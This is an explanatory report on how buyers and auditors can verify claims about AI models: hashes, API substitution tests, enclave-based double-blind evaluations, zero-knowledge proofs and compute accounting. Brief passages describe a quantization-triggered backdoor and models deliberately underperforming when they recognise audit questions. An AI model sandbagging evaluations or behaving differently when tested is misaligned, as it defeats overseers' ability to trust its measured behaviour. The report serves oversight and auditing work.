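Quantization is common because it saves memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller copy usually behaves much like the original, but not always. Sharif cites research on an attack that testing only the full-precision version would miss, because the model looks harmless at full precision and misbehaves once quantized. The attack's success rate was 88.7%.

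CoSAI wants anyone who fine-tunes or quantizes a model to sign the new version. The new signature identifies the new files, but does not make the old test results apply to them. If the hospital group runs a 4-bit copy to save money, it should ask for that copy's refusal score, with the same system prompt and filters, or measure it again. Hardware attestation can help with the separate question of whether a tester actually ran the test on that copy.

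### The Llama 4 leaderboard dispute

In April 2025, Meta publicly attached a score to the wrong version of a model. On April 5 it announced Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. That put Maverick in second place, but the score belonged to "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Meta's own materials described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality".

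In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on April 8, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model. It promised to publish more than 2,000 of the comparisons and to add the released version to the ranking. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the published answers as long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. On April 12 the released version was in 32nd place. Many models had nearly the same score, so the fall in rank probably exaggerates the difference in quality.

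Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants". Gabriel said the experimental version was optimised for chat and also performed well on LMArena, and that Meta had now released its open-source version for developers to customise. A Meta executive separately denied a rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. The Verge found that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules, and LMArena then changed them.

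Meta's announcement did mention the experimental version, so the statement was accurate if read closely. If LMArena had published a hash beside each score, everyone who downloaded Maverick could have seen that the 1417 score came from different files. This would work less well for a model that a company runs on its own computers, because the leaderboard would have to rely on the company for the hash.

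### When the buyer never receives the files

Many buyers use a model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the provider's computers and receive text back. These buyers have no model files to hash. The provider can save money by quantizing the model or by sending some requests to a cheaper one. Buyers can look for such changes by statistically comparing the answers they receive with answers from the declared model.

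Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers to the same prompts from a provider and from the original weights, then tested whether the two sets could plausibly come from the same source. The test's median power (the probability that it detects a real difference) was 77.4% across a range of changes, with about 10 answers per prompt. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights. A difference doesn't prove cheating, since the provider may have added a watermark or fine-tuned the model.

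Even trivial differences can make a test flag a mismatch. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) traced one discrepancy to a provider that omitted the blank space at the start of each answer. Honest providers also choose different system prompts and settings, and *CertClaim* (2026) notes that a test built around one reference setup may wrongly flag these choices as a model substitution.

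*API-TAIL* (2026), published in October, describes a test designed for this problem. The buyer needs a copy of the declared model's weights and sends, say, 200 prompts to the provider. The buyer's copy then calculates how surprising it finds each answer. For the token at position t, the surprise sₜ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the declared model gave to that token. If Hₜ is the surprise the model would expect on average at that point and σₜ² is the variance, the answer's score is

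z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

An answer that the declared model wrote should usually score near zero. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, shifts all the scores together. The test therefore finds the temperature at which the scores average zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. If honest scores followed an ideal bell curve, an average of about 0.3 in 200 would exceed 3 by chance. Real providers' settings produce more, so the researchers set the alarm threshold by simulating 16 to 19 honest configurations.

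They tried the test on 26 services that they judged honest, which offered Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. No service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. When they simulated a provider that sent 10% of requests to another model, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 situations. One audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU, so a buyer who gets an alarm can repeat the audit with new prompts before accusing anyone. If the results are independent, two false alarms in a row would happen less than 0.5% of the time.

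The test was weakest at telling Qwen3.8-27B from the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B. When the developer's own copy of the older model answered 10% of ordinary user requests, the test's power was zero, even with 400 prompts. A provider gains little from this swap, because the two models are the same size and probably cost about the same to run. But the swap would matter to the hospital group, since a safety result for one release may not hold for the next.

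API tests are also unreliable at detecting quantization. *API-TAIL* analysed services that declared 4-bit weights, but kept them separate from the 26. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Gao and colleagues' test detected 8-bit copies of a smaller Llama model less than 20% of the time, and often close to 5% of the time, which is about its false alarm rate. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that detecting a 4-bit copy depends on the model and the prompts. A buyer who needs full precision should require it in the contract and not rely on noticing the difference.

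Closed models are harder still, because the buyer has no weights to compare with. A buyer using a reseller can compare its service with the maker's own API. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions at the edge of what a model knows, where each model tends to repeat its own mistakes. It detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine services. However, a method with a true false-alarm rate of 17% would still raise none in 16 checks about 5% of the time.

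Resellers need checking. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and 11 of them failed a test of the model's identity. The researchers treat these results as supporting evidence, not proof.

If the buyer deals directly with the maker of a closed model, statistical tests can only compare the model's current answers with earlier ones, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). These tests can detect a change after the purchase, but not whether the model was the declared one to begin with. To check for changes, the hospital group could save answers to a fixed set of prompts during its clinicians' trial and send the same prompts every month.

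Stronger checks generally need the provider's help. In one approach, the provider commits to hashes of the model's internal calculations, which a verifier can recompute. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by checking only a small fraction of requests cryptographically, and reports that this slowed the service by less than 1%. Even then, the buyer learns only that the provider ran the model it committed to. To connect that model with the one in the safety report, the commitment and the report must refer to the same weights.

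## How can evaluation results be verified?

The hospital group can check its supplier's 97% refusal score by rerunning the test, because it has the weights and can get the questions. Outsiders cannot do this for a closed model if the tester also keeps the questions secret. The developer will not share the weights because they are valuable and a thief could misuse them, and the tester will not share the questions because the developer might train on them, deliberately or by accident. Buyers and the public see only the score, so they have to trust the developer and the tester.

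In practice, the tester usually sends its questions through the developer's API, where they arrive as readable text, and relies on a contract in which the developer promises not to keep them. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. They know of no outside tester that has received a frontier model's weights just to keep its questions secret.

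Protected hardware can run the test without letting either side see the other's files. Cryptographic proofs can show, without special hardware, that a score came from particular weights.

### What the chip signs

Atlas shields training from a machine's owner by using trusted execution environments, also called enclaves. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a cloud company that examined the memory would find only encrypted data.

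Before sending a secret to an enclave, the sender needs to know what program is running in it. The check works like this:

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control.
2. The sender gives the enclave a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, the random number and a public key that the enclave has just created.
4. The sender checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. It also looks for its own random number, which rules out an old report.
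5. If everything matches, the sender encrypts the secret so that only this enclave can read it.

The hashes in the signed report, called a hardware attestation, are of little use unless the sender knows which program they belong to. Developers can therefore publish source code that produces an identical file whenever anyone compiles it. An auditor can then compile the code and compare its hashes with those in the report.

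The program can also put the hash of its own output into the report, which ties a test result to the software that produced it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) tested this on an emulated security chip. The check caught a changed model hash, an old report sent again, and a forged result attached to a genuine report. Because the chip was emulated, the experiment tested the procedure but not the security of real hardware.

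### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a complete procedure for auditing a secret model with secret questions. The auditor first agrees the test program and the questions with a regulator. The rest goes as follows:

1. Prepare. The provider sends its encrypted model to an enclave, which makes a quantized copy small enough for the audit hardware. Providers whose model already fits can skip this step.
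2. Audit. The provider uploads the copy to a fresh enclave, and the auditor uploads the test program and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the enclave, and releases one overall result.
3. Publish. The signed result goes into a transparency log. The designers also publish the enclave's software and build instructions.
4. Use. Another enclave fetches the log entries and loads the model, but stops if the model's hash does not match. Users send it encrypted prompts and receive an attestation with each answer.

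| Attestation | What it binds together | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Hashes of the original model and the quantized copy | The copy came from this original |
| Audit | Hashes of the copy, test program and questions, plus the result | This copy got this result on this test |
| Use | Hashes of the model, prompt and answer, plus the audit result | This answer came from the model with that result |

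The main weakness is that a provider can test a quantized copy of the model and then serve the original to customers. Schnabl and colleagues consider the copy's result a valid approximation, and the first attestation establishes where the copy came from. But the copy and the original may still behave differently, as in the quantization attack that Sharif cites.

### What the enclave costs

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, stored at 4 bits per weight, on AWS Nitro Enclaves without a GPU. The researchers sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages used to test for harmful answers.

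| | Enclave, 4-bit | Ordinary processor, 4-bit | GPU, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave itself barely affected the score. With 500 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance easily explains the gap between 51.4% and 52.6%. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the GPU's higher score to its greater precision and longer context. A buyer who compared an attested 51.4% with a published 58.9% might suspect cheating even though only the settings differed.

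The paper reports that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but its own table does not support this. The figure matches the ordinary processor:

2.61 / 0.12 ≈ 21.7.

For the enclave, the ratio is

5.80 / 0.12 ≈ 48.

The enclave's machine cost $0.38 an hour and produced 1.84 tokens per second, or 6,624 an hour. That works out to about $5.74 per 100,000 tokens, which confirms the higher number. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU, since the enclave cost only about 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor.

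NVIDIA's recent GPUs can join the protected environment, which removes most of this overhead. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) measured a 4–8% throughput loss on the H100 chip. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports an 11.5–20.2% loss when the chip handled several requests at once.

Software probably explains much of the variation. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that on the newer B200 each command from the main processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in protected mode. Standard software, which sends many commands for every token, lost 30–40% of its speed. The main fix was to record the commands once and replay them as a single sequence. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3%, even with a model spread over four or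 eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the protection holds.

At the speeds in the table, an evaluation that generates 500,000 tokens would take about 75 hours in the Nitro enclave and about 41 minutes on the GPU. If protection reduced the GPU's speed by 20%, the evaluation would take 52 minutes, so speed is no longer a good reason to refuse such a test.

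### Google's double-blind tests

In August 2026 Google tried the method on one of its Gemini Flash Lite models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the tests, in which Google could not see the questions and the testers could not see the weights. One tester, AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used questions that no model had processed before, from the reserve set of the safety benchmark AILuminate. The other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

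AVERI's test ran on one H100 GPU in Google's cloud. PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, managed the exchange. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an earlier trial in 2024, in which Anthropic and the UK's AISI used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

Each side has to approve the other's program before the enclave runs it, because a program could copy the questions out. This review can expose trade secrets in the code, even if the weights and questions are encrypted. PySyft lets a company black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data outside the enclave.

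The pilot did not fully meet this standard. Trask and colleagues report that rewriting Gemini to use only open-source functions would have taken too much work, so AVERI knowingly accepted some code it could not inspect. Outsiders also cannot reproduce individual builds of the enclave's operating system. Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its own services signed and checked the attestation report. A third company's cloud and an independent attestation service would have given AVERI better evidence that Google could not see its questions. Even in the pilot, Google would have had to deliberately subvert its own security product to read the questions, whereas with an ordinary API a careless logging setting might expose them.

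Trask and colleagues give no scores for Gemini, so the public has no result to check yet. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. Others are working on similar arrangements. TikTok describes ManaTEE, a tool that runs a popular set of test scripts in an enclave, for companies that want to prove a score to a customer. Tinfoil (2026), whose platform runs software in enclaves, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain that lets auditors test a developer's weights without receiving them.

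If the hospital group were considering a closed model, it could test the model on real patient messages inside an enclave without showing the messages to the vendor. Trask and colleagues mention the precedent of MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI on data that stays with the hospital. MedPerf has evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models in the same type of Google enclave.

### Signed entries for a model card

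Laminator, a system from Duddu and colleagues, uses enclaves to produce individual model card entries. A small program called the measurer reads the model and the test data inside the enclave, hashes both, and calculates a property. The chip then signs the result together with the hashes. The output follows the structure of Hugging Face's metadata, so a verifier's software can assemble a card from signed entries. The verifier also keeps a list of which properties each measurer may report, so it can reject a fairness result from a program approved only for accuracy.

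For accuracy, the measurer counts correct answers. For fairness, the example in the paper compares how often the model gives two groups the same decision:

difference = | P(refusal for group A) − P(refusal for group B) |.

If a lending model turned down 30% of women and 22% of men, the difference would be 8 percentage points. To test robustness, the enclave slightly alters copies of the test data to try to cause mistakes, then measures the model's accuracy on them. A developer cannot swap in easier examples because the enclave creates and hashes the altered data itself.

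Across six models with up to 14.7 million parameters, Laminator's hashing and signing added at most 0.35% to the time for an accuracy test. In the longest test, they took 0.14 seconds out of about 109 minutes. The baseline was a test already running in an enclave, so these figures exclude the enclave's own slowdown. Duddu and colleagues did not time the fairness or robustness attestations.

Language models are thousands of times larger, but the extra time should still be manageable. The slowest accuracy test hashed about 120 megabytes a second. At that rate, hashing a 140-gigabyte model would take about 20 minutes, and one hash is enough for a whole evaluation.

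Attesting every answer caused a much larger relative slowdown, from 40% to almost 4,000%, because the chip needed 23–32 milliseconds per signature and the small models answered very quickly. Duddu and colleagues suggest having the chip attest a signing key once and then using that key to sign answers in software, which took under 5 milliseconds per answer. A language model usually needs seconds to answer, so the delay would hardly matter.

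An attested accuracy of 95% shows little about a model if the company wrote the test questions and made them easy. Laminator therefore accepts certificates from outside organisations. For instance, a benchmark's publisher can sign the hash of the official test set, and the verifier can compare it with the hash in the attestation.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof lets the verifier check a score without trusting a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment C, a short value that fixes the weights W without revealing them. It then proves a statement of this form:

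there are weights W with commitment C such that F(W, xᵢ) = yᵢ for every question xᵢ, and the answers yᵢ get the score s under the published marking rule.

Software translates every step of the model's exact calculation into equations and tests them with random challenges, which a prover with even one wrong step would almost certainly fail. The software derives the challenges by hashing the earlier parts of the proof, so the finished proof is a file that anyone can check later. If another model marks the answers, the developer must also prove that model's calculation or publish the answers for others to mark.

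The developer needs the questions to run the model and build the proof, so this method keeps the weights secret but not the test. It would suit a tester who reveals the questions only after the developer has published the commitment C, because training on them would then change C. The tester would need new questions for the next model.

Until recently, such proofs were practical only for small models. Schnabl and colleagues described the 2024 version, by South and colleagues, as orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports proving times for GPT-2 on a CPU, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports times for an older system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B. Newer GPU systems are much faster. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the output of a 32-billion-parameter model on one GPU. The paper also describes Anthropic's FlashProve,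 which handles a 400-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Parameters | Proving speed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.12 billion | 104 seconds for 16 tokens, on 32 processor threads |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.77 billion | 526 seconds for 16 tokens, on 32 processor threads |
| Llama-2-7B (zkLLM) | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one inference |
| Qwen2.5-32B (Sable) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, on one GPU |
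| Llama 4 Maverick (FlashProve) | 400.7 billion, about 16 billion of them used per token | About 111 tokens a second on one GPU, in batches |

The hardware differs, so the table gives only a rough comparison. Sable still takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it. But a proof for 4,096 tokens costs only about 6.4 cents, so proving a test of 1,000 questions of that length would cost about $64 and take 26 hours on one GPU. The verifier would have to download about 140 gigabytes of proofs and spend about five hours checking them on one processor core.

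Proofs do not yet cover long tasks. The longest sequence that Solberg proved had 16,384 tokens, whereas AISI lets an agent use 2.5 million in its cyber tests, about 150 times as many. The computation needed for a proof also grows faster than the length of the text, because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and repeated proofs would eventually leak a closed model's weights. Solberg intends Sable for auditors of open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only the model's most likely next token. This is enough for a multiple-choice question, but a refusal test needs the whole answer, for which FlashProve has an optional, looser check. According to Solberg, that check also accepts an answer that someone has cut short, so a harmful reply might pass as a refusal if its opening sentence sounded cautious.

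Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary decimal arithmetic on a GPU can give slightly different results from run to run. On one standard text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. For two Qwen3 models, the scores on MMLU and a mathematics test were within 1.7 points of the originals. If a company proves a score for the whole-number version and then sells the original, the buyer faces the same problem as with the quantized copy in Attestable Audits.

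Song (2026) tries to avoid this in *FlashProve-Next* by proving answers from models as companies normally run them. The system needed 450 seconds of GPU time for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and Song has not finished the mathematical argument that the system hides the weights.

Other researchers save time by proving only part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs of randomly chosen layers for models of up to 70 billion parameters. This works well against a provider that has replaced the entire model, since every layer would be wrong. A small change is harder to catch. If the verifier checks 8 of 80 layers, it misses a change to one layer 90% of the time.

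### What a genuine score can hide

Enclaves depend on the chip maker and on the chip's security. In an evaluation, the developer may control the machine and have a reason to tamper with it. Attacks published in 2025 got around the memory protection of some processors that support enclaves. An attacker who can read an enclave's memory can steal the questions or the weights, and one who obtains the chip's signing key can forge any score. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on different makers' hardware so that users can choose which attestation to believe. But each additional enclave also receives the secrets, so a flaw in any of them could leak the model.

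Attestation can also miss faults in the software around the chip. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a flaw that could have exposed users' messages while attestation still passed. Meta fixed it by extending the checks at start-up. A verifier therefore needs an up-to-date list of safe versions and should reject all others.

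An attestation from even a perfect enclave covers only one run, so a developer can still choose which run to publish. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which a leading developer tested 27 private versions of a model on the site now called LMArena and published the best. If 27 equally good versions would each score 80% on average, with a typical chance error of 2.8 points, the best of them would score about 86%, and its attestation would still be genuine.

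If a test is public, the developer can run it privately first and ask for an attestation only when the result is good. Buyers could require a record of every version tested, but they would have to trust the developer to keep it complete. Secret questions make selective reporting harder, because the developer cannot run the test without the auditor, who can count the runs.

Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Schnabl and colleagues list deliberate underperformance in evaluations among the problems that audits face. If a model recognised the audit questions and hid an ability, the enclave would record the weak performance. The customer could later see different behaviour from the same weights, with matching hashes. Realistic questions reduce this risk, which is another reason for the hospital group to test with its own messages.

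Finally, the test itself may be poor. In the ToxicChat benchmark, only 1.78% of the prompts are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, or about 9 in a sample of 500. The prototype gave 12 toxic answers, a rate of 2.4%. An attestation can confirm that count, but the count is very weak evidence of how well the model would resist a determined attacker. Someone with expertise, such as an independent auditor, has to judge whether a test suits its purpose, and keeping the questions secret makes that harder for everyone else.

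### Tests that the public can replay

Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, argues that outsiders should eventually be able to run a developer's safety tests again. Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, compares AI models with proprietary operating systems, whose makers commonly give each component a hash. A model's name gives no such assurance, since the "Model 4.5" that a customer uses tomorrow may differ from today's. The proposal has three steps:

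1. The developer publishes a hash of every version it deploys as part of the model's name, and runs the model so that the same input always gives the same output.
2. The developer runs the tests for its system card in an enclave, which records the complete transcripts, the hashes of the inputs and an attestation.
3. The developer places the exact model in escrow, to be released under conditions fixed in advance. One possible condition is that public models have already overtaken it on every risk that the developer tracks.

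After the release, anyone could check the hash and rerun the tests. Tang adds that before then, zero-knowledge proofs could link particular answers to the hidden model.

The first step requires more than a hash. Sokolov points out that nobody can reproduce a randomly sampled answer without the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator. The software and hardware must also perform the arithmetic in the same order. The whole-number models that Solberg uses would remove this obstacle, with some loss of accuracy. Replaying a test would also make its questions public, so testers would have to agree to disclose them when the model comes out of escrow.

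The escrow step would do little for a hospital choosing a model this year, because the model might not be released from escrow until years after the purchase. It would mainly affect the developer, which would know while writing the system card that outsiders could one day compare every transcript with the real model. This raises the chance that someone detects a false declaration. The effect depends on someone other than the developer holding the model and deciding when the release condition has been met, and Tang does not say who that should be.

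## How can claims about training data and compute be checked?

Outsiders can rerun a safety test if they have the model and the questions, but rerunning a frontier model's training just to check it is impractical because it takes thousands of chips for months. A verifier therefore has to work from records of the original run and can repeat only a small part of it.

Such records can show that a developer used a dataset much more easily than they can show that the developer used nothing else. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied how states could check each other's AI work. They expect their methods to work for a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily for a rule about all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with little compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of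 the original training, according to research cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). A check that accounted for 98% of a developer's compute could therefore miss an entire fine-tuning run on undeclared data.

### Replaying parts of the training

Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each based on a batch of examples. Developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a failure. A method from 2021 called proof of learning uses these checkpoints as evidence:

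1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and records which examples it used between each one and the next.
2. The verifier picks some of these intervals at random.
3. For each interval, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the training on the recorded examples.
4. The verifier compares the result with the later checkpoint.

When a verifier reruns part of the training, the result will rarely match the developer's checkpoint exactly, because different chips round numbers differently, so the verifier has to accept small differences. The final checkpoint's hash must also match the released model's.

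Ansari describes a stricter version by Yonadav Shavit. Software built into the chips would save and hash the weights during training, and could send the records to a server the verifier trusts. This would make it harder for a developer to invent a training history afterwards. The replay would run on computers that both sides trust, since the verifier would handle the developer's weights and data.

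Suppose that a run has 1,000 intervals and the verifier replays 20 of them, which costs about 2% of the original compute. If the developer faked 100 intervals, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

If the developer faked only one interval, the chance of catching it is 2%. The checkpoints also need storage. A thousand checkpoints of a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights take up 140 terabytes, and resuming the training exactly requires storing other data as well.

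A dishonest developer may also be able to pass the replay with false examples that have nearly the same effect as the real ones, because the replay shows only that the recorded examples lead from one checkpoint to the next. Baker and colleagues list detecting such data as an open problem, and Duddu and colleagues, who built Laminator, cite research showing that the 2021 method is easy to evade. Ansari concludes that proof of learning still needs research before regulators can use it.

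### Proving a statistic without showing the data

Sometimes a verifier needs only one fact about the data. The hospital group might want to know whether women wrote roughly half the messages in its supplier's fine-tuning data, since a model trained mostly on men's messages might serve women worse. But the supplier can't show the group that data, because it contains other hospitals' patient messages.

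*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) compares ways to prove such a statistic privately. The method that needs less computation checks the finished model for traces of the statistic. The verifier trains many small models on its own data, some with the required share of women and some with other shares. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their first-layer weights and applies it to the developer's model. The verifier needs access to that model's weights and data similar to the developer's, and the classifier makes mistakes.

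The more reliable way uses two servers run by separate companies. The developer splits every number x in its data into two random-looking parts:

x = x₁ + x₂ (mod Q),

where Q is a large fixed number. Each server gets one part, which reveals nothing by itself. Using a cryptographic protocol, the servers jointly calculate the statistic and train a model on the same data. The verifier combines their results and checks that this model gives the same answers as the one on offer. The data stays secret as long as the two companies do not collude, but someone has to repeat the whole training under encryption for each check.

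Duddu and colleagues therefore combine the two methods. If the verifier sets the classifier to wrongly accept at most 5% of models, a rejected developer can ask for the cryptographic check. If it instead limits wrongful rejections to 5%, it runs the cryptographic check on a random sample of the accepted developers. Suppose it has accepted 100 developers, 5 of them wrongly, and checks 40. It has a 93% chance of finding at least one false declaration, but on average it will find only two of the five.

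The experiments used small models, including a classifier with three trained layers that estimated age from X-rays of hands. The statistic was the share of female patients, which varied from 20% to 80%. Training many comparison models is practical at that size, but a verifier could not afford it for a large language model. Proving the share of female patients also doesn't show that the patients consented or that the messages came from the hospitals the supplier named.

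### Recording the training in protected hardware

Laminator can attest both the statistic and the training. For the statistic, hashing the dataset and signing the result added 0.04 seconds for a census table of about 24,000 records and 1.1 seconds for about 12,000 face photographs.

Laminator's proof of training, the signed statement that ties a finished model to its data and settings, also added little to training time. The increase was at most 0.32% for six models with between 12,290 and 14.7 million parameters, and only 0.12 seconds for the longest run, which took 59 hours. These figures again exclude the enclave's own slowdown. For comparison, Laminator cites a zero-knowledge system that needed 72 seconds for one pass through about 262,000 records with logistic regression, a much simpler model.

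Laminator's training ran entirely on ordinary processors, whereas developers train large models on GPUs. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that protected GPUs could not yet share a workload. Asad and Grunseid's tests with up to eight protected GPUs show that this limit has eased, at least for running models. Eight GPUs may be enough for the hospital group's supplier to fine-tune a small model, so the group could reasonably ask for an attested run. No comparable system exists for frontier training runs, which use thousands of chips.

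### Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, replace the protected hardware with mathematics. Their system proves that a released model came from a public base model through a declared series of training steps, without revealing the data. It has five stages:

1. Commit. The developer publishes the base model's hash and a Merkle root of the dataset. The hash for each example also covers a note of its source and licence.
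2. Sample. A shared random seed determines which examples go into each batch, so the verifier can recompute the selection. If the selection must stay secret, the developer proves instead that every example belongs to the committed dataset.
3. Prove each update. For every training step, the developer proves that it calculated the change in the weights correctly from the batch. Each proof contains the model's hash before and after the step.
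4. Combine. Software merges the proofs for all the steps into a single proof.
5. Verify. The verifier checks that proof against the published hashes and training settings.

Proving changes to every weight would be too slow, so the system relies on LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If W is a grid of weights, the model uses

W + BA,

where B and A are much thinner grids. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million weights, a LoRA addition of rank 8 has

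8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536

weights, about 0.4% as many.

Each step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, for LoRA ranks of 8 and 16 and texts of 2,048 tokens. At that speed, proving a fine-tuning run of 5,000 steps would take 23 to 43 hours, though the developer can prove steps in parallel. The final proof was 4–6 megabytes and took less than 0.2 seconds to check. The proofs use approximate arithmetic, which raised the models' perplexity by 2–3%, meaning they became slightly worse at predicting text.

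If the hospital group's supplier published such a proof, the group could verify declaration (b), the named base model, and much of (c), the fine-tuning data. The hashes form an unbroken chain from the base model to the released weights, so the supplier could not have added an hour of training on another dataset in between. Because the proof covers every step, it comes closer than a replay of random intervals to showing that the supplier used no other data.

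However, the committed dataset could still contain the safety test's questions or carry a false licence label, as Books3 did. The proof also does not cover what went into the base model.

### Testing a finished model for a particular text

When a developer has kept no usable records, outsiders can only examine the model. They can use a membership inference test to estimate whether a text was in the training data, usually by measuring how well the model predicts it. If the model predicts the text much better than comparable texts that cannot have been in the training data, the tester concludes that it probably was.

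The model may also predict a text well because the text is conventional, or because the training data quoted or summarised it. It may have trained on a text once among trillions of words and retained almost no trace of it. Akgül and colleagues cite research concluding that these tests cannot reliably confirm or refute that a developer used a particular record, especially for very large models.

Suppose a test flags 60% of the books a model was trained on and wrongly flags 5% of other books. A publisher checks 1,000 books, 100 of which were in the training data. The test flags 60 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900, so only 57% of the flagged books were in the data, and the test misses 40 that were. These results could justify asking the developer for records, but not a conclusion about any single book.

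The evidence is much stronger if a model can recite several pages of an obscure book word for word, because it could hardly have done so without seeing them. Even then, the text may have come from a copy on another website, not from the dataset the rights holder suspects. If the model can't recite the book, that shows very little. If a rights holder wants proof that a book was left out, the developer has to commit to its dataset before training.

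### Accounting for compute

Compute is easier to check than data in one respect. Training a frontier model takes many expensive chips and a great deal of electricity, and inspectors can count chips and measure power without reading anyone's files. Compute accounting uses this to look for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe it in similar terms:

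1. The operator of a data centre declares its chips and keeps a register of what they did.
2. The verifier establishes how many chips there are and how long they ran, using inspections, electricity meters and cameras.
3. The verifier checks a sample of the declared work, for example by replaying parts of it on computers that both sides trust.
4. The verifier subtracts the confirmed work from the total. If too little is left for a forbidden training run, the operator cannot have hidden one there.

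Let N be the number of chips, r the number of operations each can do per second and t the time in seconds. The data centre's capacity is

C = N × r × t.

For 100,000 chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of NVIDIA's H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, the capacity over 30 days is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶.

If the verifier matches 70% of this to confirmed work, 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations remain, which is too few for a training run of 10²⁶. If it matches only 60%, about 1.04 × 10²⁶ remain, and a hidden run would fit. In general, the share that the verifier must match to rule out a run of size T is

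1 − T / C,

which here is about 61%.

For the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, the share that must be matched rises to 96%. It also rises over longer periods, because a developer can save a hidden model and continue training it the next month. A good result for each month separately is therefore not enough. Ruling out a 10²⁶ run in the same data centre requires matching 87% over 90 days and 97% over a year.

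### How fast could the chips have run?

Baker and colleagues report that utilisation, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that does useful work, ranges from below 1% to around 90%, and that about 50% is common in training. The verifier can measure how long the chips ran, but it needs to estimate how much computation they could have done in that time.

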